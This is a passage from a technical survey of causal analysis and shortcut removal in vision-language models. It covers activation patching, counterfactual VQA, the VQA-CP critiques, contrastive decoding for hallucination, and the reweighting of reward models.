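Patching can also create combinations of values that never occur in ordinary use. When a researcher replaces only the values at the image positions, the image tokens may represent a yellow banana while the question's tokens still hold traces of a blue one. Later layers may respond to this mismatch in ways that reveal little about how the model normally works. Schaumlöffel and colleagues found many negative mediation fractions, especially in InternVL, and suggest that some copied values were incompatible with the other picture.

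*reward-lens* (2026) describes software that tries to detect this problem in reward models. It cites a 2025 paper, *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, for the finding that some large patching effects come from circuits that ordinary inputs never activate. The software first records a component's values on ordinary inputs. It then measures how far a patched value a lies from their average μ, given their usual spread Σ:

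D = √((a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ))

By default, it flags values with D above 2 and treats them as suspect if the patch also had a sizeable effect. However, D grows with the number of components in the vector. For 1,000 independent components, D is typically about 32 even on ordinary inputs, so a limit of 2 would flag nearly everything unless the software rescales the distance. Checking one component at a time can miss a mismatch between components that each look normal.

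Disabling a head by setting its output to zero also puts the network in an unusual state. Schaumlöffel and colleagues reduced this problem for image tokens by replacing them with an average token.

### Components that compensate for each other

A component can contribute to an answer even if disabling it changes nothing, because other components may take over. The same problem arose with the snow and the coats, either of which was enough for the answer "yes".

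In Qwen-VL 7B, Lietzow and colleagues disabled 21 promoting heads together and then one at a time. Of the answers that changed when they disabled the whole group, 85.5% did not change when they disabled any single head. In PaliGemma 3B, the figure was 35.3%, and one head accounted for most of the group's effect. A search that tests heads individually would therefore work much better for PaliGemma 3B than for Qwen-VL 7B.

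A later part of the network can also rebuild information that a researcher has removed. When Cui and colleagues replaced the image tokens so that they no longer carried information about the order of the squares, accuracy fell substantially but stayed above chance. In this condition, swapping only the squares' tokens at layers 11 to 20 did change the answer, which suggests that the language model had computed the order itself. The removal test alone would therefore have understated how much the intact model relied on the encoder for the order.

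### Noise or a matched picture

The choice between noise and a matched picture determines what patching measures. Noise damages everything in the image, so a token can have a large effect by restoring general information about the scene. A matched picture changes only the banana's colour, so the effect is specific to colour. Lietzow and colleagues cite Zhang and Nanda, who favour altered inputs that resemble ordinary ones in their 2024 study of patching methods.

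Two kinds of damage can give different results. In the study by Kumar S and colleagues, the correlation between importance and overlap in LLaVA-NeXT was 0.042 with noise from a diffusion process and −0.022 with blur. Both values are close to zero, so the overall finding stayed the same. But the average contribution of the most influential token in Qwen-2.5 was 0.54 with noise and 0.80 with blur.

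### The choice of score

Zhang and Nanda also recommend measuring a patch's effect by the difference between two answers' scores. But a patch can change this difference just by lowering the original answer's score, as with Gemma's city puzzles.

Fractions such as the restoration score can also be misleading because they divide by the difference between two runs, which may be tiny. Suppose the original picture scores 0.30 and the noisy one 0.29. A patch that raises the score to 0.31 then has a causal contribution of 2, although it moved the score by only 0.02. A few such cases can dominate an average over many pictures, so researchers should report the raw differences as well.

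When a model gives a longer answer, researchers have to choose what to measure. To test how well a model locates an object, Schaumlöffel and colleagues scored the coordinates of a box but left out brackets and other fixed symbols, which are easy to predict and would have dominated the score. For recognition, they had the model answer a yes-or-no question during patching, because the order of objects in a list varied too much. The recognition heads they found therefore matter for confirming that a named object is present, and a model may use other heads when it has to name the object on its own.

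## Subtracting the shortcut from the answer

If researchers can measure how much a language prior adds to an answer's score, they can subtract that amount and have the model answer from the remaining scores. In the banana example, this corrected the model's answer from "yellow" to "green". The example took its scores as given, but a working system has to compute the counterfactual score, which is the score an answer would get if the model had the question but had never combined it with the image.

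### How counterfactual VQA works

Niu and colleagues get that score by building their model, counterfactual VQA, from three networks, or branches. The question branch receives only the question, the image branch only the image, and the joint branch both. Each branch scores every candidate answer, and we can call the three scores z_q, z_v and z_k. A fusion function h then combines them in one of two ways:

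SUM: h = log σ(z_q + z_v + z_k)

Harmonic: h = log [Z / (1 + Z)], where Z = σ(z_q) × σ(z_v) × σ(z_k)

The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If a branch's input is missing, a learned constant c, which is the same for every answer, takes the place of its score. The model chooses the answer with the largest total indirect effect:

TIE = h(z_q, z_v, z_k) − h(z_q, c, c)

Training uses one loss each for the fused score, the question branch and the image branch. Each loss is the negative log probability of the correct answer under the corresponding score. The second loss trains the question branch to guess the answer from the wording, so it learns the language prior. A fourth loss adjusts only c, bringing the probabilities from h(z_q, c, c) close to those of the full model. Without it, c could become so large that the second term in the SUM version would be near zero for every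 answer, and subtracting it would change almost nothing.

### When the question and the image agree

The choice of fusion function matters. As a made-up example, suppose the question is "Is there a dog in the picture?", the question branch gives "yes" a score of 3 and "no" a score of −1, and the image branch and c are both 0.

| Photograph | Answer | Joint branch | SUM, all branches | SUM, question only | TIE, SUM | TIE, harmonic |
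|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly no dog | yes | 0 | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| | no | 3 | −0.13 | −1.31 | 1.19 | 0.59 |
| Dog half hidden | yes | 1 | −0.02 | −0.05 | 0.03 | 0.29 |
| | no | 0.2 | −1.17 | −1.31 | 0.14 | 0.09 |

For the first photograph, the ordinary SUM score favours "yes" and the subtraction corrects it to "no". For the second, the question branch and the joint branch both favour "yes", but the SUM version still answers "no" after the subtraction. This is because the logarithm of σ cannot exceed zero, and the question alone already brings the score for "yes" close to that limit, so the image can add almost nothing. The harmonic version answers "yes" for the second photograph.

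The SUM version can therefore reject an answer because the wording favours it, even when the image supports it too. This fault would raise the score on a benchmark where the answer favoured by the wording is usually wrong.

### Results on VQA-CP

Niu and colleagues tested their model mainly on such a benchmark, VQA-CP (VQA under Changing Priors), from 2018. It groups existing questions by their first few words and their answer, and puts each whole group in either the training set or the test set. So if "no" is the usual answer to a type of question in training, it is rare in the test.

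The table gives accuracy in percent for two base models of that period, UpDn and S-MRL. The last column comes from models retrained on VQA v2, the balanced dataset that Goyal and colleagues built.

| Model | VQA-CP v2, all | Yes/no | Number | Other | VQA v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn | 39.74 | 42.27 | 11.93 | 46.05 | 63.48 |
| UpDn, harmonic | 49.74 | 74.81 | 18.46 | 45.19 | 63.73 |
| UpDn, SUM | 53.55 | 91.15 | 13.03 | 44.97 | 63.54 |
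| S-MRL | 38.46 | 42.85 | 12.81 | 43.20 | 63.10 |
| S-MRL, harmonic | 51.27 | 77.80 | 20.64 | 45.76 | 62.49 |
| S-MRL, SUM | 55.05 | 90.61 | 21.50 | 45.61 | 60.94 |

A ten-point gain for UpDn with no loss on VQA v2 was a strong result in 2020, but nearly all of the gain came from yes-or-no questions. On "other" questions, such as those about colours or objects, UpDn scored slightly below its published result.

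The subtraction also accounts for only part of the gain. When Niu and colleagues ran UpDn themselves, it scored 37.69%. They then trained it with the harmonic version's extra branches but answered with the joint branch alone, and it scored 47.97%. Subtracting the question's effect raised this to 49.74%, so training with the extra branches produced about 10 points of the 12-point gain. In the SUM version, the subtraction added 6.3 points of the 15.9-point gain. Without the image branch, UpDn scored 49.53% in the harmonic version and 53.55% in the SUM version, so that branch made little difference.

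The benefit depends heavily on the constant c, which represents what the researchers assume a model would answer without input. When the constants followed each answer's frequency in the training data, accuracy with S-MRL and SUM fusion fell from 55.05% to 38.06%, about the score of the unmodified model. It fell to 27.52%, far below the unmodified model, when each answer had its own freely learned constant.

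### RUBi, Learned-Mixin and useful context

RUBi and Learned-Mixin, two methods from 2019, also train a question-only branch beside the main model. At test time they discard it and answer with the joint branch. Niu and colleagues show that this amounts to choosing the answer with the largest natural indirect effect, which sets the question's direct path to its reference value. RUBi's fused score is z_k × σ(z_q), so the two effects are:

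NIE = (z_k − c) × σ(c)

TIE = (z_k − c) × σ(z_q)

Since c is the same for every answer, the NIE ranks the answers as z_k does. Choosing by TIE instead requires changing a few lines of code. It raised RUBi's accuracy on VQA-CP v2 from 47.11% to 54.69%, while accuracy on VQA v2 fell from 61.16% to 60.53%. The improvement on VQA-CP v2 was again on yes-or-no questions (68.65% to 89.90%) and number questions (20.28% to 32.39%), and accuracy on the rest fell by about a point.

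Learned-Mixin adds the logarithms of the two branches' outputs and learns how heavily to weight the question for each item. The same change could improve it by over 8 points with the best constant c, but training c with its loss did not produce that value.

The factor σ(z_q) lets the method keep what Niu and colleagues call good language context. When a question offered the choice "large or small", RUBi tended to answer "yes" or "no", apparently because the question began with "is this". The corrected version answered with a size, but it made other mistakes, such as answering "houses" for a church and "vegetables" for peas.

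But the same factor lets some bias back in. For a question about the colour of a banana, σ(z_q) is larger for "yellow" and "green" than for "two", which is useful, but it is also larger for "yellow" than for "green", which is the bias the method is meant to remove. The formula separates a direct path from an interaction, and each can contain both legitimate and illegitimate hints.

### A benchmark with a known reversal

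Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020), in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, argued that many of the gains on VQA-CP did not show better use of images. They identified three bad practices. Methods exploited the fact that answers common in training are rare in the test set. Researchers tuned these methods on the test set, since VQA-CP has no official validation set. They also checked performance on ordinary data only after retraining on VQA v2, where answers are balanced, leaving little prior to reverse.

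To show how much this could matter, they built deliberately useless methods. One ignores the image and picks an answer at random, with a probability inversely proportional to how often that answer followed the question's first words in training. Another runs an ordinary model and rules out its highest-scoring answer. A third, closer to published methods, also trains the model on questions paired with random images and penalises it for giving the correct answer a high probability for those pairs.

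They also held out 8,000 of VQA-CP's training questions to test the same trained model on data with the familiar answers. Their experiments did not include counterfactual VQA, so the last two rows come from Niu and colleagues, who later reported this check for their own model.

| Method | Reversed test, all | Reversed test, yes/no | Held-out training questions, all | Held-out, yes/no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
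| Ordinary UpDn-type model | 38.82% | 42.98% | 64.73% | 79.45% |
| Random answers, inverted | 31.81% | 83.25% | 24.35% | 55.36% |
| Favourite answer ruled out | 40.61% | 82.44% | 30.90% | 44.12% |
| Random images, strongest setting | 55.37% | 83.89% | 54.24% | 64.22% |
| Counterfactual VQA, UpDn, harmonic | 49.74% | 74.81% | 65.47% | 79.09% |
| Counterfactual VQA, S-MRL, SUM | 55.05% | 90.61% | 57.86% | 66.24% |

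The random guesser answered 83% of the reversed yes-or-no questions correctly, more than any published method in the comparison by Teney and colleagues. A high score on these questions is therefore weak evidence that a model uses the image.

The two versions of counterfactual VQA gave different results on this check. With S-MRL and SUM fusion, the model answered 91% of yes-or-no questions correctly when the usual answers were reversed, but only 66% when they were not. A model that relied on the image should do about equally well on both. The gap is consistent with the fault in the dog example, where SUM rejected an answer that the wording favoured. The harmonic version with UpDn scored 75% and 79%, so it did not simply reverse the answers, and the criticism applies to it much less.

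Teney and colleagues recommend judging methods on "other" questions, which are hard to guess. The harmonic version scores 45.19% on these, below the 46.05% published for UpDn but above the 43.95% from their own run of a similar model and the 41.72% from the run by Niu and colleagues. Whether the method helped therefore depends on which baseline is used.

### Sentiment and sarcasm

*Counterfactual Reasoning for Out-of-distribution Multimodal Sentiment Analysis* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2022) applied the same subtraction to video clips of people giving opinions. The models judge sentiment from the words, the voice and the picture. In the training data, the word "movie" appears more often in negative clips than in positive ones, so a model can learn to treat it as a sign of a bad review.

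Their method, CLUE, adds a text-only branch to an existing model and fuses the two with the SUM function. It subtracts τ times the text-only score, where τ sets how much of the text's direct effect to remove. To test it, the researchers searched for a data split whose links between words and sentiment differed as much as possible from those in training.

On these shifted clips from the MOSEI dataset, CLUE raised MAG-BERT's accuracy at classifying sentiment as positive or negative from 76.41% to 80.51%. With seven levels of sentiment, accuracy rose from 45.88% to 48.66%. Two other base models improved by similar amounts.

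CLUE also did slightly better than MAG-BERT on most measures on ordinary test clips, but Sun and colleagues turned off the subtraction for those clips and used the total effect. Anyone applying the method would need to know beforehand whether the old associations still held. The experiments do not show how much the subtraction hurts performance when those associations hold, which is the information that exposed the problem with VQA-CP.

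The sarcasm detector that Wu and colleagues built also subtracts misleading context, but treats that context as the mediator and aims to keep the natural direct effect. In its simplest form it needs no extra training:

p = p₀ − α × p_i − β × p_t

Here p₀ is the model's prediction from the full input, p_i its prediction from the misleading image context alone, and p_t its prediction from the misleading text alone. Wu and colleagues choose the weights α and β on validation data. Another model finds the context by masking the meaningful parts of the text, and the researchers use attention weights to choose which parts of the picture to alter. They acknowledge that attention may pick out the wrong parts, as the earlier comparison of attention with answers suggests.

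The gains were small. The subtraction raised accuracy from 86.74% to 87.68% for a Qwen2-VL-7B model already trained on the task. A more elaborate version reached 88.42%. It also trains separate copies of the model to give the wrong label when they receive only misleading context, and a router chooses which copies to use for each item. The router found few of the items that needed correction: 6.5% of those with misleading images and 13.3% of those with misleading text.

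With a perfect router, accuracy would have been 92.40%. This figure overstates what better routing could achieve, because the router's labels depend on how much probability each run gives to the correct answer, which is information that no deployed system could have.

### Visual contrastive decoding

Most current models have no separate branches to switch off. Visual contrastive decoding (VCD), which Leng and colleagues proposed in 2023, runs the whole model twice instead, once with the real image and once with a version covered in random noise. It scores each possible next token as follows:

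adjusted score = (1 + α) × score with real image − α × score with noisy image

With α at its usual value of 1, the adjusted score is the ordinary score plus the difference between the two runs. That difference is the image's total effect for that question, with the noisy image as the reference. VCD therefore gives extra weight to what the image adds but does not remove the prior.

This is meant to reduce hallucinations, here meaning mentions of objects that are not in the picture. The noise should leave the model with little except its priors, so an object that scores well in the noisy run may be a hallucination. Instruction contrastive decoding (ICD) keeps the image and adds a misleading instruction to the second run. Self-introspective decoding (SID) keeps only the least important image tokens in the second run.

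Subtraction can also promote an absurd token that scored badly in both runs. All three methods guard against this by discarding every token whose probability with the real image is less than β times that of the top token, where β is commonly 0.1.

### Why contrastive decoding raised scores

*The Mirage of Performance Gains* (Yin, Si and Wang, 2025) traces the improvement on POPE to two side effects. The right answer to half of POPE's questions about objects is "yes". The table shows results for LLaVA-v1.5-7B on two parts of the benchmark when the model always gives its most probable answer.

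| | Ordinary | VCD | Noisy image alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO photographs: accuracy | 87.1% | 88.6% | 76.7% |
| COCO photographs: "yes" answers | 39.2% | 46.4% | 28.2% |
| GQA, misleading objects: accuracy | 80.9% | 78.0% | 71.5% |
| GQA, misleading objects: "yes" answers | 54.0% | 63.3% | 41.3% |

The noisy image made the model answer "no" more often, rather than report objects that were absent. Subtracting the noisy-image run pushed the answers towards "yes", which helped where the model had answered "yes" too rarely and hurt where it had already done so too often.

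For comparison, Yin and colleagues tested two methods unrelated to hallucination. The first added "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt and scored 87.6% on the COCO photographs. The second changed the answer to "yes" whenever the probabilities of "yes" and "no" were close, and scored 89.6%, one point more than VCD.

The other side effect appears when the model samples its answer according to the probabilities. Asked whether a picture contained a mobile phone, LLaVA gave the correct answer, "no", a probability of 91.2% and "yes" 8.8%, so sampling would produce the wrong answer about once in eleven attempts. With β at 0.1, the cut-off is 9.12%, which removes "yes", so the model always answers "no". On the GQA part of POPE, the cut-off without subtraction raised accuracy by an average of 1.4 points across three models and three sets of questions, compared with 2.0 points for VCD. Yin and colleagues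 say the cut-off explains nearly all of the gain, but these averages suggest about 70%.

On other benchmarks, VCD made LLaVA worse when the model always chose its top token. LLaVA's score on MME's perception questions fell from 1475.1 to 1389.9, and its captions included invented objects more often.

### Does the correction depend on the error?

*Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (Bendre, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested the mechanism more directly. A useful correction should lower the score of "yes" when the object is absent and leave it unchanged when the object is present. The researchers ran LLaVA-v1.5-7B on 9,000 POPE questions and selected those it answered "yes", about 260 of them wrongly and 3,453 correctly. For each one, they measured how much the second run changed the difference between the scores of "yes" and "no".

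| | VCD | ICD | SID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average shift towards "yes", object absent | +3.32 | −0.17 | +1.61 |
| Average shift towards "yes", object present | +3.60 | −0.06 | +3.11 |
| Probability of ranking a wrong "yes" as more suspect than a right one | 52.3% | 63.9% | 69.1% |
| Accuracy on POPE | 85.04% | 85.04% | 85.89% |
| Accuracy with the method's average shift for every question | 86.48% | 84.93% | 86.43% |

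The uncorrected model was about 85.5% accurate. VCD shifted 96.5% of the wrong answers further towards "yes", and its shift separated wrong answers from right ones no better than chance. Replacing each question's shift with the method's average removed all information about the individual picture from the shift, yet accuracy rose for VCD and SID. A single constant that the researchers tuned on these questions reached a higher accuracy, 86.9%.

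Bendre and colleagues checked that their test could have found a real correction by trying it on an artificial one, which they made from a probe that detects whether the object is present. The artificial correction ranked wrong answers as more suspect than right ones 88.5% of the time, so the test is sensitive enough.

They conclude that the shift is unrelated to hallucination for all three methods, but that is too strong for SID. SID raised "yes" about twice as much for objects that were present, and a ranking that is right 69% of the time contains some information. The researchers discount it because hallucination explains under 3% of the variation in the shift. But only about 7% of the "yes" answers were wrong, and a rare event can't explain much variation even when its effect is substantial. The problem with SID is that it also raised "yes" for objects that were absent.

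For captions, they compared VCD to the cut-off alone and to greedy decoding, which always chooses the most probable token. The table gives the percentage of captions that mention an object that isn't in the image.

| | LLaVA-v1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 57.4% | 31.2% | 33.5% |
| VCD | 57.2% | 28.8% | 33.5% |
| Sampling with the cut-off only | 53.4% | 23.5% | 29.7% |
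| Greedy decoding | 50.0% | 22.8% | 29.4% |

VCD did worse than its cut-off alone in all three models, so the subtraction made results worse here. A further control replaced VCD's adjustment with random noise and kept the cut-off, and LLaVA's figure was 51.4%. The noise was weak, so this control differs little from sampling with the cut-off, but it confirms that the gain did not come from the content of the adjustment.

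They also found that each method raised the scores of invented objects in the finished captions more often than it lowered them. That count is biased, because raising a word's score makes the word more likely to appear. Among the ten most probable tokens at each step, chosen or not, six of the nine combinations of model and method lowered the scores of invented objects slightly more often than they raised them. But the scores of real objects usually moved in the same direction, and only SID with LLaVA clearly raised the scores of real objects and lowered those of invented ones.

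These controls cover small open models, and the analysis of individual shifts covers only one model. For these models, the two studies make a strong case against VCD as a remedy for hallucination. A new method of this kind should at least beat greedy decoding and a constant shift towards "yes".

### Subtracting the wrong prior

All of these methods subtract a proxy for the shortcut. In counterfactual VQA, the proxy is the output of a question branch that exists only to learn the prior. The joint branch also receives the question and may have learned the same prior. If so, subtracting the question branch's effect doesn't remove the prior from the joint branch.

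Training the branches together reduces the problem. If the question branch predicts "yellow", the fused score is already high for yellow bananas, so the joint branch gains less from learning the same association. This probably explains why UpDn's joint branch improved by ten points before any subtraction. But the question branch may not absorb the whole prior, and it may also learn associations that the joint branch would not have used.

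A stand-in can look reasonable and still match the model's shortcut poorly. CLUE's text branch uses simple word vectors, while the models it corrects use BERT, which can learn subtler associations between phrases and sentiment. VCD's noisy run was supposed to reveal a tendency to report likely objects, but it produced more "no" answers. The subtraction was exact in both cases, but CLUE removed the effect of a different model and VCD removed the effect of an unusual input.

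Editing only the suspected cue and comparing how much the main model's and the text branch's scores change could directly test whether the branch captures the shortcut. If replacing "movie" with a neutral word lowers the main model's negative score by 2 points but the text branch's by only 0.2, the branch does not represent the shortcut well, and giving the subtraction more weight would also magnify the branch's unrelated errors.

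Patil, Maharana and Bansal raise a similar objection in *Debiasing Multimodal Models via Causal Information Minimization* (2023). They argue that features from a single input, such as the question, only roughly capture a model's biases. They instead model the bias as a confounder, a common cause that makes two variables correlate when neither causes the other. The way people collected a dataset can be a confounder. Workers who wrote questions while looking at the photographs asked about objects they could see, which affected both the questions and how often "yes" was correct.

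In this view, a model can be biased without having a separate path from question to answer that could be removed. Patil and colleagues instead compress the features of a biased model until only the simplest predictive information remains, treat this as the confounder, and use it to correct the model. Their method does not assume that the bias comes from the text, but it does assume that biases are simpler than the intended evidence. This is often true, but it would fail for a question that can properly be answered from a single patch of colour.

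### Repairing reward models during training

Another option is to change what the model learns instead of adjusting its answer. Li and colleagues did this for reward models, which score candidate answers. These models had lost little accuracy without images when the test and training data came from the same source.

They first measured how far the text-only shortcut explained the failures on data from other sources. For each reward model, they trained a text-only twin on the same examples and divided the new test items by whether the twin chose the preferred answer. The model with images was on average 39.5 points less accurate on the items its twin got wrong. Some of this gap arises because some items are hard for both models, but its size suggests that the two had learned much the same rule.

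POVID, one of the three datasets, shows where such a rule can come from. Its designers made bad answers by inserting false details into good ones, which often added descriptions the question had not asked for. A reward model can therefore reject the longer, more descriptive answer without checking the picture. The model trained on POVID scored 100% on POVID's test items and 47.8% on another dataset, where guessing gives 50%. The text-only models remained accurate when the researchers balanced the lengths of good and bad answers, so length was not the only cue.

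The repair trains the model and its text-only twin side by side. Let L be the model's loss on a training example and L_t the twin's loss on the same example without the image. The model's loss is then multiplied by this weight:

weight = L_t / (L + L_t)

If the text reveals the answer, L_t might be 0.1 and L 0.3, so the example gets a weight of 0.25. If the twin fails and L_t is 0.9, with L still at 0.3, the weight is 0.75. The model therefore learns mostly from examples where the text is not enough. The researchers discard the twin after training, so the finished model needs no more compute to run than an ordinary one.

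Average accuracy on data from other sources rose from 68.1% to 78.5%, while accuracy on data from the same source fell from 91.4% to 90.2%. Smaller versions of the model gained 6.4 and 6.8 points on the other sources. This is better evidence than a gain on VQA-CP because the other sources were existing datasets, not a deliberate reversal of the training answers, and because the same trained model was tested on both kinds of data.

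The researchers then used the reward models to choose the best of 64 answers from InternVL2-8B, with GPT-4o as the judge. Without selection, InternVL2-8B scored 43.4 on the MM-Vet benchmark.

| Reward model's training data | MM-Vet, standard training | MM-Vet, reweighted training |
|---|---|---|
| VLFeedback | 49.0 | 50.2 |
| POVID | 46.7 | 47.3 |
| RLHF-V | 39.9 | 44.5 |

With standard training on RLHF-V, choosing among 64 answers gave a worse result than taking a single answer. Reweighting turned this into a small improvement. The gains with the other two datasets were about a point or less, much smaller than the ten-point rise in accuracy on pairs of answers.

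Like counterfactual VQA, the method treats everything a text-only model can learn as a shortcut. Some of what that model learns is legitimate, since a self-contradictory answer is bad whatever the picture shows. Reweighting reduces the influence of such examples without removing them, which may be why accuracy on familiar data fell by only 1.2 points.
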